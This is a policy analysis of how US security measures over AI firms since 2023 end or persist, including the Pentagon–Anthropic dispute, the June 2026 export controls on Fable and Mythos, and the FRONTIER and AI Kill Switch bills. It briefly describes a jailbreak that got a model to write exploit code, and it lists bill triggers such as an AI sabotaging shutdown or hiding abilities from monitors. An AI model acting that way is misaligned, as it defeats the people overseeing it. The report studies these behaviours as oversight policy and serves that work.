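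The groups partly re-formed after the occupation ended in 1952. Parliament relaxed the antitrust law in 1953. Many of the new small shareholders had already sold their shares, and companies from the same former group bought them, often with loans from the group's old bank. Mitsubishi's trading company reassembled in 1954 and Mitsui's in 1959. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which the commission had split into three, reunited in 1964, and the two main successors of Japan Iron and Steel merged in 1970.

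The reforms partly succeeded. The families never regained control, and Japan kept its ban on holding companies until 1997. The new groups, known as keiretsu, had no central owner to direct all their members. Some of the splits also lasted. The commission divided the largest brewer into the companies now called Asahi and Sapporo, which still compete.

### What made reversal easier or harder

Separation was easiest when each part could operate by itself. Asahi and Sapporo each had breweries and customers, and RCA had factories by 1932. But the hundreds of firms that replaced the Japanese trading companies were mostly too small to do the old companies' work and had good reason to merge again. An order creating a single national AI project could keep later separation possible by leaving each lab with its own computing centre and a complete research team.

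The share distribution divided the ownership of RCA but not its knowledge, and its patents remained a problem for decades, much as Alcoa's had complicated the sale of wartime aluminium plants. A court can open a patent to everyone because the invention is already public, but officials cannot release secret enrichment methods without creating the danger that secrecy was meant to prevent.

Customers influenced the outcome too. Power companies wanted private reactors and supported the change in the law. The government was the main customer for aircraft, and it had little reason to end the pool because it gained from the low royalties. An AI arrangement that gave the government cheap access to several labs' models would create the same problem, so an agency that does not buy the models should decide whether to renew the arrangement.

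Political support for undoing a consolidation can disappear before the work is finished. In Japan, the occupation dissolved the main holding companies before American policy changed, and that reform lasted, but the later plan to split operating companies was mostly not carried out. It would therefore make sense to take the hardest and least reversible steps first. RCA's deadlines partly followed this approach, since the directors had to leave within days and half of the shares had to be divested within three months.

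These cases show that a patent pool can outlive its purpose by 40 years, but not how often such things happen. They are well known partly because they led to long disputes. A wartime arrangement that firms quietly dropped in 1919 would have left few records, so famous cases probably make consolidation look more durable than it usually is. Four industries are also too few to show which influence matters most. If separable units, patents, secrecy, buyers and political will could each only help or hinder, there would be 32 possible combinations, and these industries cover at most four. The Japanese case is especially hard to apply elsewhere because a foreign army was in charge of the country and the owners had no court that could stop it.

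## AI measures taken on security grounds since 2023

American officials have used security powers over AI firms several times since 2023, and some of these measures have ended. None of them has a publicly known expiry date.

| Measure | Basis | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty for developers, October 2023 | Defense Production Act | Revoked after 15 months |
| Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, March 2026 | Supply chain security law of 2018 | In force; rehearing requested |
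| Pentagon's parallel designation of Anthropic, 2026 | Narrower procurement law | Struck down in August 2026 |
| Licence requirement for Mythos and Fable, June 2026 | Export control law | Withdrawn after 18 days |
| Limited preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Government request | Broad launch approved after 12 days |
| Framework for new frontier models, August 2026 | Executive order | Finished but unpublished |
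| White House accord, September 2026 | Signed pledge | In effect |

### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden signed the order containing the reporting duty on 30 October 2023. The duty covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any developer was known to have used by then. His officials wanted to learn about dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, before a model reached the public. President Trump had campaigned against the order, saying it hindered innovation, and he revoked it on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025.

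The reporting duty was easy to end because little depended on it. The Commerce Department had proposed but not finalized a regulation requiring quarterly reports, and no firm had built a plant or hired staff to serve the government. The government kept the reports developers had already sent and the AI Safety Institute, a model-testing office that the department had set up soon after Biden's order. The new administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in 2026 Commerce relied on it to judge the risks of Anthropic's models.

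In January 2025, Biden's Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put export controls on the weights of some advanced models. The department rescinded it that May, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, but Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it. The difference matters to firms because officials can resume enforcing an existing rule without writing a new one.

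Dropping the rule also left Commerce without a published category for model weights. When the department wanted to restrict two models a year later, it sent a private letter to one company. The old rule would not have fitted that case well, since it covered weights and the letter covered access to running models. Still, the move resembled what happened during the Gulf War, when the Defense Production Act lapsed and the government turned to an older, harsher law.

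### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic began over contract terms. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept.

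The department also threatened to use the DPA to make Anthropic comply. Amodei refused on 26 February. He objected that the department was threatening both to label the company a security risk and to treat Claude as essential to national security.

No order under the Defense Production Act (DPA) followed, so no court examined whether the Act can make a company change what its product will do. The Act's priority power much less clearly lets officials rewrite a firm's terms of sale than move their orders to the front of the queue. A threat like this is difficult to unwind because it can change what firms agree to without producing an order that could expire or that a judge could cancel. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work within about a day of the government's move against Anthropic. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center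 for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, argues that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to its rival.

On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. He relied on a 2018 law that lets agencies exclude products at risk of sabotage or manipulation. Anthropic learned of the decision by email the next day. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, by 2 September. Hegseth made a parallel designation under a narrower procurement law, and Trump ordered the whole government to stop using the company's products.

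The Pentagon and Anthropic give different reasons for their break. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could alter Claude's guardrails and weights, and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. This made him doubt that the software would keep working when the military needed it. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding and said it has no remote off switch for Claude. It also said that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the government was punishing it for its views on safety. Hegseth and Trump accused the company of endangering American lives with ideological posturing, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

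The courts have split. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily suspended several of the measures in late March. On 27 August she struck down the parallel designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and an order from Hegseth that barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. But Congress had assigned challenges under the 2018 law to the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled against Anthropic on 25 September by two votes to one.

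Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law covers anyone who manipulates a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic trains restrictions into each new version of Claude, and the department cannot keep using a model that never changes. The majority also found that Hegseth had acted because the company refused a contract term, so free speech was not the issue. Katsas wrote that the final decision on how to balance the risks belonged to the President and the Secretary (quoted in Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read the law as covering intentional subversion and warned that any firm that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

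Hegseth's designation has no end date. The 2018 law tells agency heads to review such decisions every year, but the reviewer is the same official who made the decision. The yearly renewals under the National Emergencies Act have the same weakness. Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. Anthropic also has few ways to remove the cause of the designation, because any company that trains its own models could train new restrictions into them. Its surest way out is probably to accept the contract term it was resisting. A measure that ends when the firm gives in is a bargaining tool, and it may end long before or long after any danger has passed.

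The appeals court ruled too late to prevent much of the designation's effect. The removal deadline had passed three weeks earlier, and Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The majority considered any failure to give advance notice harmless, because Anthropic had a chance to respond afterward and did not change Hegseth's mind. Hegseth also made the measure harder to undo by using two laws, since a company with an even chance in each of two independent cases has only one chance in four of winning both.

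On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. If Anthropic wins, it can compete for defence work again but will not automatically get back the work that went to its rivals.

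### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected organisations in June 2026. The models have the same underlying abilities, but Fable has more safeguards. On 12 June, a few days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular export. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

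The requirement applied to every foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not cover.

Lutnick wrote that he feared Anthropic's models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable to find software flaws and write code showing how to exploit them. Anthropic called this a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems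 "for all users"*. Anthropic found in tests that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same results. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, and said the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risk. The department did not publish that evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell which side was right about the danger.

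Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

Neither power clearly applied. The regulation concerns particular countries, while Lutnick's letter covered foreigners from every country. The department had also issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, Mayer Brown points out, and Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access. A group of House members wrote to the department on 18 June that Lutnick's letter appeared to be a significant new use of its powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

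The government's best argument is probably that access to a model is not very different from an export if it lets a foreign lab copy the model's abilities. A lab can do this through distillation, which means sending the model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review doubts that this argument is enough, because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the country exclude object code (the form of a program that a computer runs), even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

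Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the lawsuit was no longer urgent and the department remained free to rely on the same reading of the law again.

The licence requirement was to last "until further notice", according to the letter quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Export law also offers an option with a time limit. Mayer Brown suggests the department could define the technical features that worry it and list them in a holding category for new technologies. An item stays in that category for a year unless officials extend the listing or move the item to a regular category. The department used the holding category in January 2020 for software that analyses satellite images with neural networks. Such a listing takes longer to write than a letter, but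 it is public and applies to every developer.

Kessler told the committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve a letter that creates a licence requirement. Commerce could therefore impose the controls quickly and alone, while a firm that applied for a licence would have had to wait for several departments. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

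Anthropic got the controls lifted in two steps by negotiating with Commerce. On 26 June Lutnick let the company supply Mythos to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Fable stayed blocked although it had more safeguards, probably because officials could check the listed organisations but not the general public. In the letter, Lutnick kept the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the requirements (quoted in Washington Examiner, *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*).

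On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the department had re-evaluated the risk of the models reaching hostile users. Fable was available again the next day.

### What the withdrawal left in place

Eighteen days is very short compared with how long the wartime controls lasted, and the formal ending was complete. But the models returned with commitments attached, which suggests that the position of two weeks earlier was not restored, although Bove thinks it effectively was.

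Lutnick based the withdrawal on three commitments from Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. In its announcement, Anthropic added that officials could test its frontier models before release and that it would set aside computing capacity for joint research. Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms remain undisclosed, and neither side has announced an end date. Unlike the June letter, which named two models, the commitments also cover future ones, so they will not become outdated as newer models appear.

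Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. He gave no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also rejects harmless programming tasks more often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Access to Mythos was only partly restored at first. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for other partners, some of them foreign, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Commerce had by then withdrawn the licence requirement that had kept those partners out.

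Anthropic's customers had no say in this. Spencer Fane points out that their contracts probably did not cover an 18-day interruption, which is longer than the outages suppliers usually compensate with credits but may be too short to justify ending a contract. It advises customers to add clauses about government shutdowns and to make sure they can switch to another model. Customers who follow this advice will pay for a backup for years.

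Some of what remained after the controls were lifted is defensible. If the jailbreak was dangerous, the government had good reason to want a better filter and faster reporting. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, so officials had some evidence for lifting the controls. Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, and it hoped the new cooperation would lead to rules for the whole industry.

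Anthropic made its commitments under pressure from the controls and while preparing to go public, so it is hard to know which of them it would have accepted freely. The licence requirement therefore ended cleanly, but the government's influence over the company did not. Publishing the commitments with a review date and stating what would bring the controls back would have made the ending much cleaner without weakening the safeguards.

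The withdrawal also did not affect the Pentagon's measures. In late June, the Commerce Department was approving Mythos for federal agencies while the Defense Department was removing Claude from its systems. A firm that faces measures from two departments needs a way to have each one lifted.

### Voluntary arrangements

On 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's first letter, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for new frontier models. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use. Officials had 60 days to develop a classified process for deciding which models it covered. Trump stated in the order that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Like other executive orders, it remains in force until a president revokes or replaces it, unless its text sets an end date.

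Labs may still legally decline to follow the order's voluntary process, but the June controls showed them that the government can restrict a model whose release worries officials. When Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the process.

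On 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The company said it did this at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the limited launch "bad news". OpenAI described it as a short-term step, and on 8 July the administration approved a broad launch.

The preview applied to one model and ended when that model was released to the public, but the government can make the same request for every new model. If a lab releases four frontier models a year and each waits 12 days, its newest model will be restricted for 48 days of the year. Axios reports that OpenAI considered the government's reviews unsustainable.

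Officials reportedly finished the framework for these arrangements in early August but declined to publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it has an end date, how officials choose trusted partners or what a developer can do if it disagrees. The framework covers frontier models as a class, so it could keep applying to new ones indefinitely.

The Center for American Progress argues that the order, the June controls and the GPT-5.6 preview together amount to a licensing system that Congress has not explicitly authorized. It accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, subject to disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. Kessler expects more rules on frontier releases but told the House committee that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security.

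Early access can also create the kind of privilege that Tullock described. A security company that gets a frontier model weeks before its rivals can find flaws and win customers that they cannot. It would have reason to defend the arrangement, and no published rule would let its rivals apply to join.

On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI, and a separate order that day adopted it in place of "artificial intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor them for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent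 outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of all three.

The accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Amodei told reporters it was only a start. Neither Mascellino nor Basu mentions an end date or a procedure for leaving. Legally a company needs neither, because it can simply stop following the accord, but leaving might hurt a firm that depends on the administration's goodwill. The signatories noted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If Congress did that, private promises would become permanent duties, much as the War Labor Board's policy on unions did in the 1930s.

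The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Competitors can usually do this without breaking antitrust law, but an agreement to delay their releases would be riskier. A voluntary agreement under the DPA would have given them a legal defence, but it would also have required government supervision and a time limit. The accord is simpler and quicker, but it has neither control.

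### Contract terms that a firm cannot revoke

A contract can also preserve a government's rights over a model after a dispute. In March 2026, soon after the break with Anthropic, the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, proposed a clause for AI contracts. It would require suppliers to grant the government an irrevocable licence to use their systems for any lawful government purpose.

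A supplier cannot withdraw an irrevocable licence, even if it objects to how the customer uses the product, but the licence can have an end date, after which the supplier is no longer bound. If the contract does not state how long the licence lasts, the two sides may end up in court over whether it continues after the contract ends.

Irrevocable rights are common when public money paid for the work. For example, the government keeps an irrevocable licence to inventions from federally funded research. Commercial software usually comes on the seller's normal terms, and private investors paid for most of the development of today's frontier models.

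The government argues for such a clause much as Michael argued against Anthropic, saying that an army cannot rely on software its supplier might switch off during an operation. Katsas called the prospect of models shutting down unexpectedly "deeply sobering". An irrevocable licence would deal with that worry without labelling an American company a security risk, so it is in some ways the milder measure.

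The phrase "any lawful purpose" would extend the licence to uses that become legal in the future as well as those that are legal now. If Congress or a court later permitted a new kind of surveillance, the licence would cover it automatically, and the supplier could not withdraw.

How long the right would be useful depends on where the model runs. If the supplier runs it, the government needs the supplier's computers and staff, so the right is of little use once the service stops. If officials have a copy of the weights on a classified network, they can keep using the ageing model for years, including for work the supplier had tried to rule out.

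A narrower clause could protect military operations and still let the supplier leave. It could bar the supplier from suspending service during an operation and require a year's notice before it withdraws. At the end of that year, the licence would expire and officials would have to delete any copies of the weights. The government would have a year to change suppliers, about twice the 180 days the Pentagon allowed itself to remove Claude.

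## Ending clauses in the AI bills before the US Congress

The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models ended when the Commerce Secretary decided to end them, and no law set a deadline for doing so. Members of Congress have since proposed several bills that would give the government explicit power to stop a dangerous AI model. The bills differ widely in how an order to stop a model would end.

None of these bills is law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). One of the five, the Democrat Lori Trahan, has since produced a revised version that Obernolte has not formally joined. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported on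 Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act the day the FRONTIER Act came out. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release that Targeted News Service carried. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft.

The bills are unlikely to pass in this Congress. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to start again. Democrats will control the next Congress, which may help because most of the sponsors are Democrats. The President could veto any bill they pass.

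### The FRONTIER Act's sequence of orders

The July version of the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". "Imminent" means present or impending. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a kind listed in the bill, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

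The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary would normally notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem. If the danger were too imminent for that, the Secretary could act immediately but would have to explain why in writing and soon afterwards offer the developer that chance.

A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The order lapses seven days after that decision unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order. If the developer asks on day 1, the Secretary must decide by day 31, and the provisional order ends by day 38. If the developer waits until day 10, the decision may come as late as day 40, and the 45-day limit then ends the order before the seven days are up.

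The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force and, if the developer has asked for a hearing, only after deciding the case. If day 45 passes without a decision, the provisional order lapses and no final order can follow it. The Secretary also cannot issue another provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different. This closes the restart loophole that Ackerman worried about. H.R. 7688, the bill to renew the Defense Production Act, leaves that loophole open for its market controls.

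A final order requires a full written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and lapses after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding "based on the facts as they exist at the time of renewal". Keeping a model off the market for a year would take a final order and three renewals, since the first 45 days, the final order and two renewals would cover only 315 days.

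The FRONTIER Act does not limit how many times an order can be renewed, and the official who issued the order decides on each renewal. If the Secretary renews nine times out of ten, the average final order will last ten 90-day periods, or about two and a half years. By then a suspended frontier model would be obsolete. If the Secretary renews half the time, the average falls to 180 days. The value of the 90-day limit therefore depends mostly on how seriously the Secretary takes the new finding.

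The word "imminent" may not restrain the Secretary much either. The test for a suspended model is what would happen if the developer used or released it, so a model in storage could remain an imminent risk indefinitely.

### Ending an order early

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to rescind an order, fully or partly, if the developer has met the criteria for rescission, which the order must state, or if lifting the order would no longer create an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could apply for rescission at any time and would be entitled to an answer within 14 days. The Secretary could summarily reject a repeat application that presents no new facts.

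The written criteria are much better than the June controls, which Lutnick could bring back without having said what would trigger them. If the developer meets the criteria, the Secretary must lift the order even if new doubts have arisen. A cautious Secretary may therefore write criteria that are nearly impossible to meet. The developer's best chance to object is at the hearing, while the order is still new.

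Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order would also cover later models that developers train substantially on the suspended model's outputs or weights. This would keep a developer from escaping the order by renaming the model, but the order could cover more models as research continues. The restrictions on these later models would end when the order lapses, so nobody would have to lift them separately.

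### When a developer could go to court

A developer could not challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary had issued a final one, except by arguing that the law itself was unconstitutional. If the June controls had been a provisional order, they would have run their 18 days without ordinary court review. A provisional order that lapsed without a final order might never receive such review.

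Challenges to final orders and renewals would go to the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days of a lawsuit. The order stays in force meanwhile unless the court suspends it. The judge can set the order aside if it is "arbitrary, capricious" or otherwise unlawful. In applying this standard, the judge checks whether the Secretary considered the evidence and gave a sensible reason, and must usually let the order stand even if the judge would have weighed the evidence differently. The case may also take longer than 90 days, by which time a renewal may have replaced the order the developer is challenging.

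The bill does more to stop officials from switching to another law. It would make this procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A court could block any other restriction based substantially on that ground. Several of the older emergency laws failed to prevent such switching, so officials could continue an expired measure under a different power.

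Whether the exclusivity clause applies depends on the reason for the restriction. Lutnick justified the June controls by citing the risk that Anthropic's models would reach foreign military intelligence users. A future Secretary could give the same reason and argue that the clause does not apply. The developer would answer that the real concern was a cyberattack. A judge would then have to determine the government's main motive, which is difficult when the evidence is secret.

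### What changed in the revised version

Trahan's revision dropped the original bill's limits on state law. The July text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, including a requirement to get approval before releasing a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place and that the government could still block dangerous models. It does not give the time limits on that power, so the 45-day and 90-day periods described here come from the July text.

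The change gives states more room to protect their residents, but it also means that some restrictions may remain after a federal order ends. If a state required its own approval for powerful models, a developer might still be unable to offer its model there after the federal order lapsed on day 90.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would instead let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the government's cybersecurity agency, order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system. The Secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from them.

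An order would require a "covered incident" to have occurred outside testing. Examples include an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, hiding its abilities from a monitoring system, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage through conduct its developer or operator did not intend. An AI system pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended would also count, even if nobody was hurt.

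The company must then preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the technical records of how the system has run. It must tell users about the order as far as practicable and confirm to the department that it has complied. Preserving the weights helps investigators and makes the shutdown reversible, since a company that deleted them might have to retrain the model from scratch. The company keeps the weights itself, so this duty does not give officials a copy.

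Government auditors must use records, on-site inspections or other forensic methods to check that the company has carried out the order, but they do not have to check whether the shutdown is still necessary.

The Kill Switch Act sets no time limit on an order and does not require anyone to lift it. This is a bigger problem because the trigger is a covered incident, a past event, so the condition for an order stays met even after the danger ends. The FRONTIER Act instead requires a present danger. Under the Kill Switch Act, the company's best argument for ending a shutdown would be that the response must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and that a total shutdown is no longer proportionate months later.

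A company would have little time to make that argument. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to answer. If the Secretary doesn't answer, the request fails, so delay favours the government under this bill. The company can also go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, which is an advantage over the FRONTIER Act, but only within 60 days of the order. After that, a company with new evidence would have to rely on general administrative law.

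Congress could fix most of this with a short amendment that added a time limit and a duty to lift the order. Restoring a system in stages would be harder to guarantee. The bill would require companies to be able to suspend particular accounts, cut off all users or shut a system down, but the Secretary would only have to consider requiring finer controls, such as the ability to slow a system, disable one capability or move dependent services to an earlier version.

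The Secretary would also redefine each year which companies and systems the law covers, and could widen the definitions as well as narrow them. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, Commerce officials could only raise the thresholds for computing power and company size. That limit would guard against coverage gradually widening, as the Defense Production Act's definition of "national defense" did.

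The table compares the emergency orders in the two July texts.

| Feature | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident that has already happened |
| First duration | Up to 45 days, then a final order of 90 days | No limit |
| Renewal test | New finding on current facts, every 90 days at most | None, because the order does not expire |
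| Duty to rescind | Yes, if the developer meets the stated criteria or the imminent risk has gone | None |
| Court review | District court, after a final order | Appeals court, within 60 days of the order |
| Reporting to Congress | Within 3 days of an order or renewal and 7 days of its end | A report on the incident and order, with no deadline |
| Compensation | None in the clauses on duration, rescission and review | None |

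Without compensation, a company would bear the whole loss from a mistaken order. If a model earned $20 million a day, a 45-day provisional order would cost its developer $900 million in revenue and cost the Commerce Department nothing. Officials would therefore have no budgetary reason to end an order promptly. A good argument against paying a company whose model really was dangerous is that the public would be insuring it against its own carelessness. A narrower rule could require payment only when a court finds that the government had no adequate evidence.

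If Congress passed both bills as they stand, they could conflict. The FRONTIER Act would bar the use of other laws to impose restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk unless those laws expressly refer to its emergency section. The Kill Switch Act contains no such reference, but the Homeland Security Department could argue that it was responding to a past incident rather than an imminent risk. Congress could settle the matter with a single cross-reference, which it could also use to apply the 90-day limit to both powers.

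### Temporary orders and permanent approval

The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act combine permanent regulation with powers to stop models. An emergency order needs an end because it interrupts the normal rules. A permanent approval system is part of those rules, so it needs decision deadlines and a way to appeal, but not necessarily an expiry date.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The Act would provide "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, with due process for developers, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The announcement does not specify how long an emergency order could last.

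The permanent part is much larger. As Hashim and colleagues describe the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Officials could also limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities. The Secretary's power to issue emergency halts would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to begin.

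For those 18 months, the emergency halt would be the government's main tool under the Act, and officials would be tempted to use it for problems that are serious but not urgent. A halt could also turn into a permanent block. If the Secretary halted a model in month 16, the Secretary could lift the halt when the power to block releases begins in month 18 and immediately refuse the release under that power, keeping the model off the market throughout. That may be the right result for a dangerous model, but the law should require a fresh decision under the permanent standard, with its own evidence and right of appeal.

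Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Private verification organisations, not government testers, would assess the models, as they would under the FRONTIER Act.

Gersen argued that supporters of a temporary law have to act to keep it in force. Under a licensing law, inaction has the opposite effect, because the developer has to obtain a decision and the model stays off the market while officials are undecided. A firm deadline for each application would serve some of the same purpose as an expiry date in an emergency order, provided that the law also set out what happens when officials miss the deadline.

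### Disclosure, court review and an override

The Center for American Progress wants any temporary power over models to come with disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. The July FRONTIER text meets the first two conditions in part. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, and explain any redactions. Provisional orders would go only to congressional committees, so an order like the confidential June letter could still be in force for weeks before the public saw its terms. The Kill Switch Act would in practice reveal that an order exists, because the company would have to notify its users. It would also allow earlier access to a court.

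Neither of these bills includes a congressional override. Since *Chadha*, the President can veto a resolution cancelling an order, and presidents seldom sign resolutions against their own officials. An override would therefore work mainly against an order so unpopular that the administration was already close to dropping it.

Requiring Congress to approve a later renewal would give it more influence, because an order would end if either house refused. The FRONTIER Act's three-day notice to committees would leave nearly all of the 90 days to prepare for the vote. But Congress might miss the deadline for reasons unrelated to the model, as it did when it let the Defense Production Act lapse in 2025.

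### Day 89 of a disputed order

Suppose the government has suspended a model because its testers got it to carry out working attacks on hospital networks. The developer has since retrained the model. The developer's testers can no longer reproduce the attacks, but government testers still succeed in about one attempt in 50. It is day 89 of a 90-day order, and independent experts disagree about whether the remaining danger is serious.

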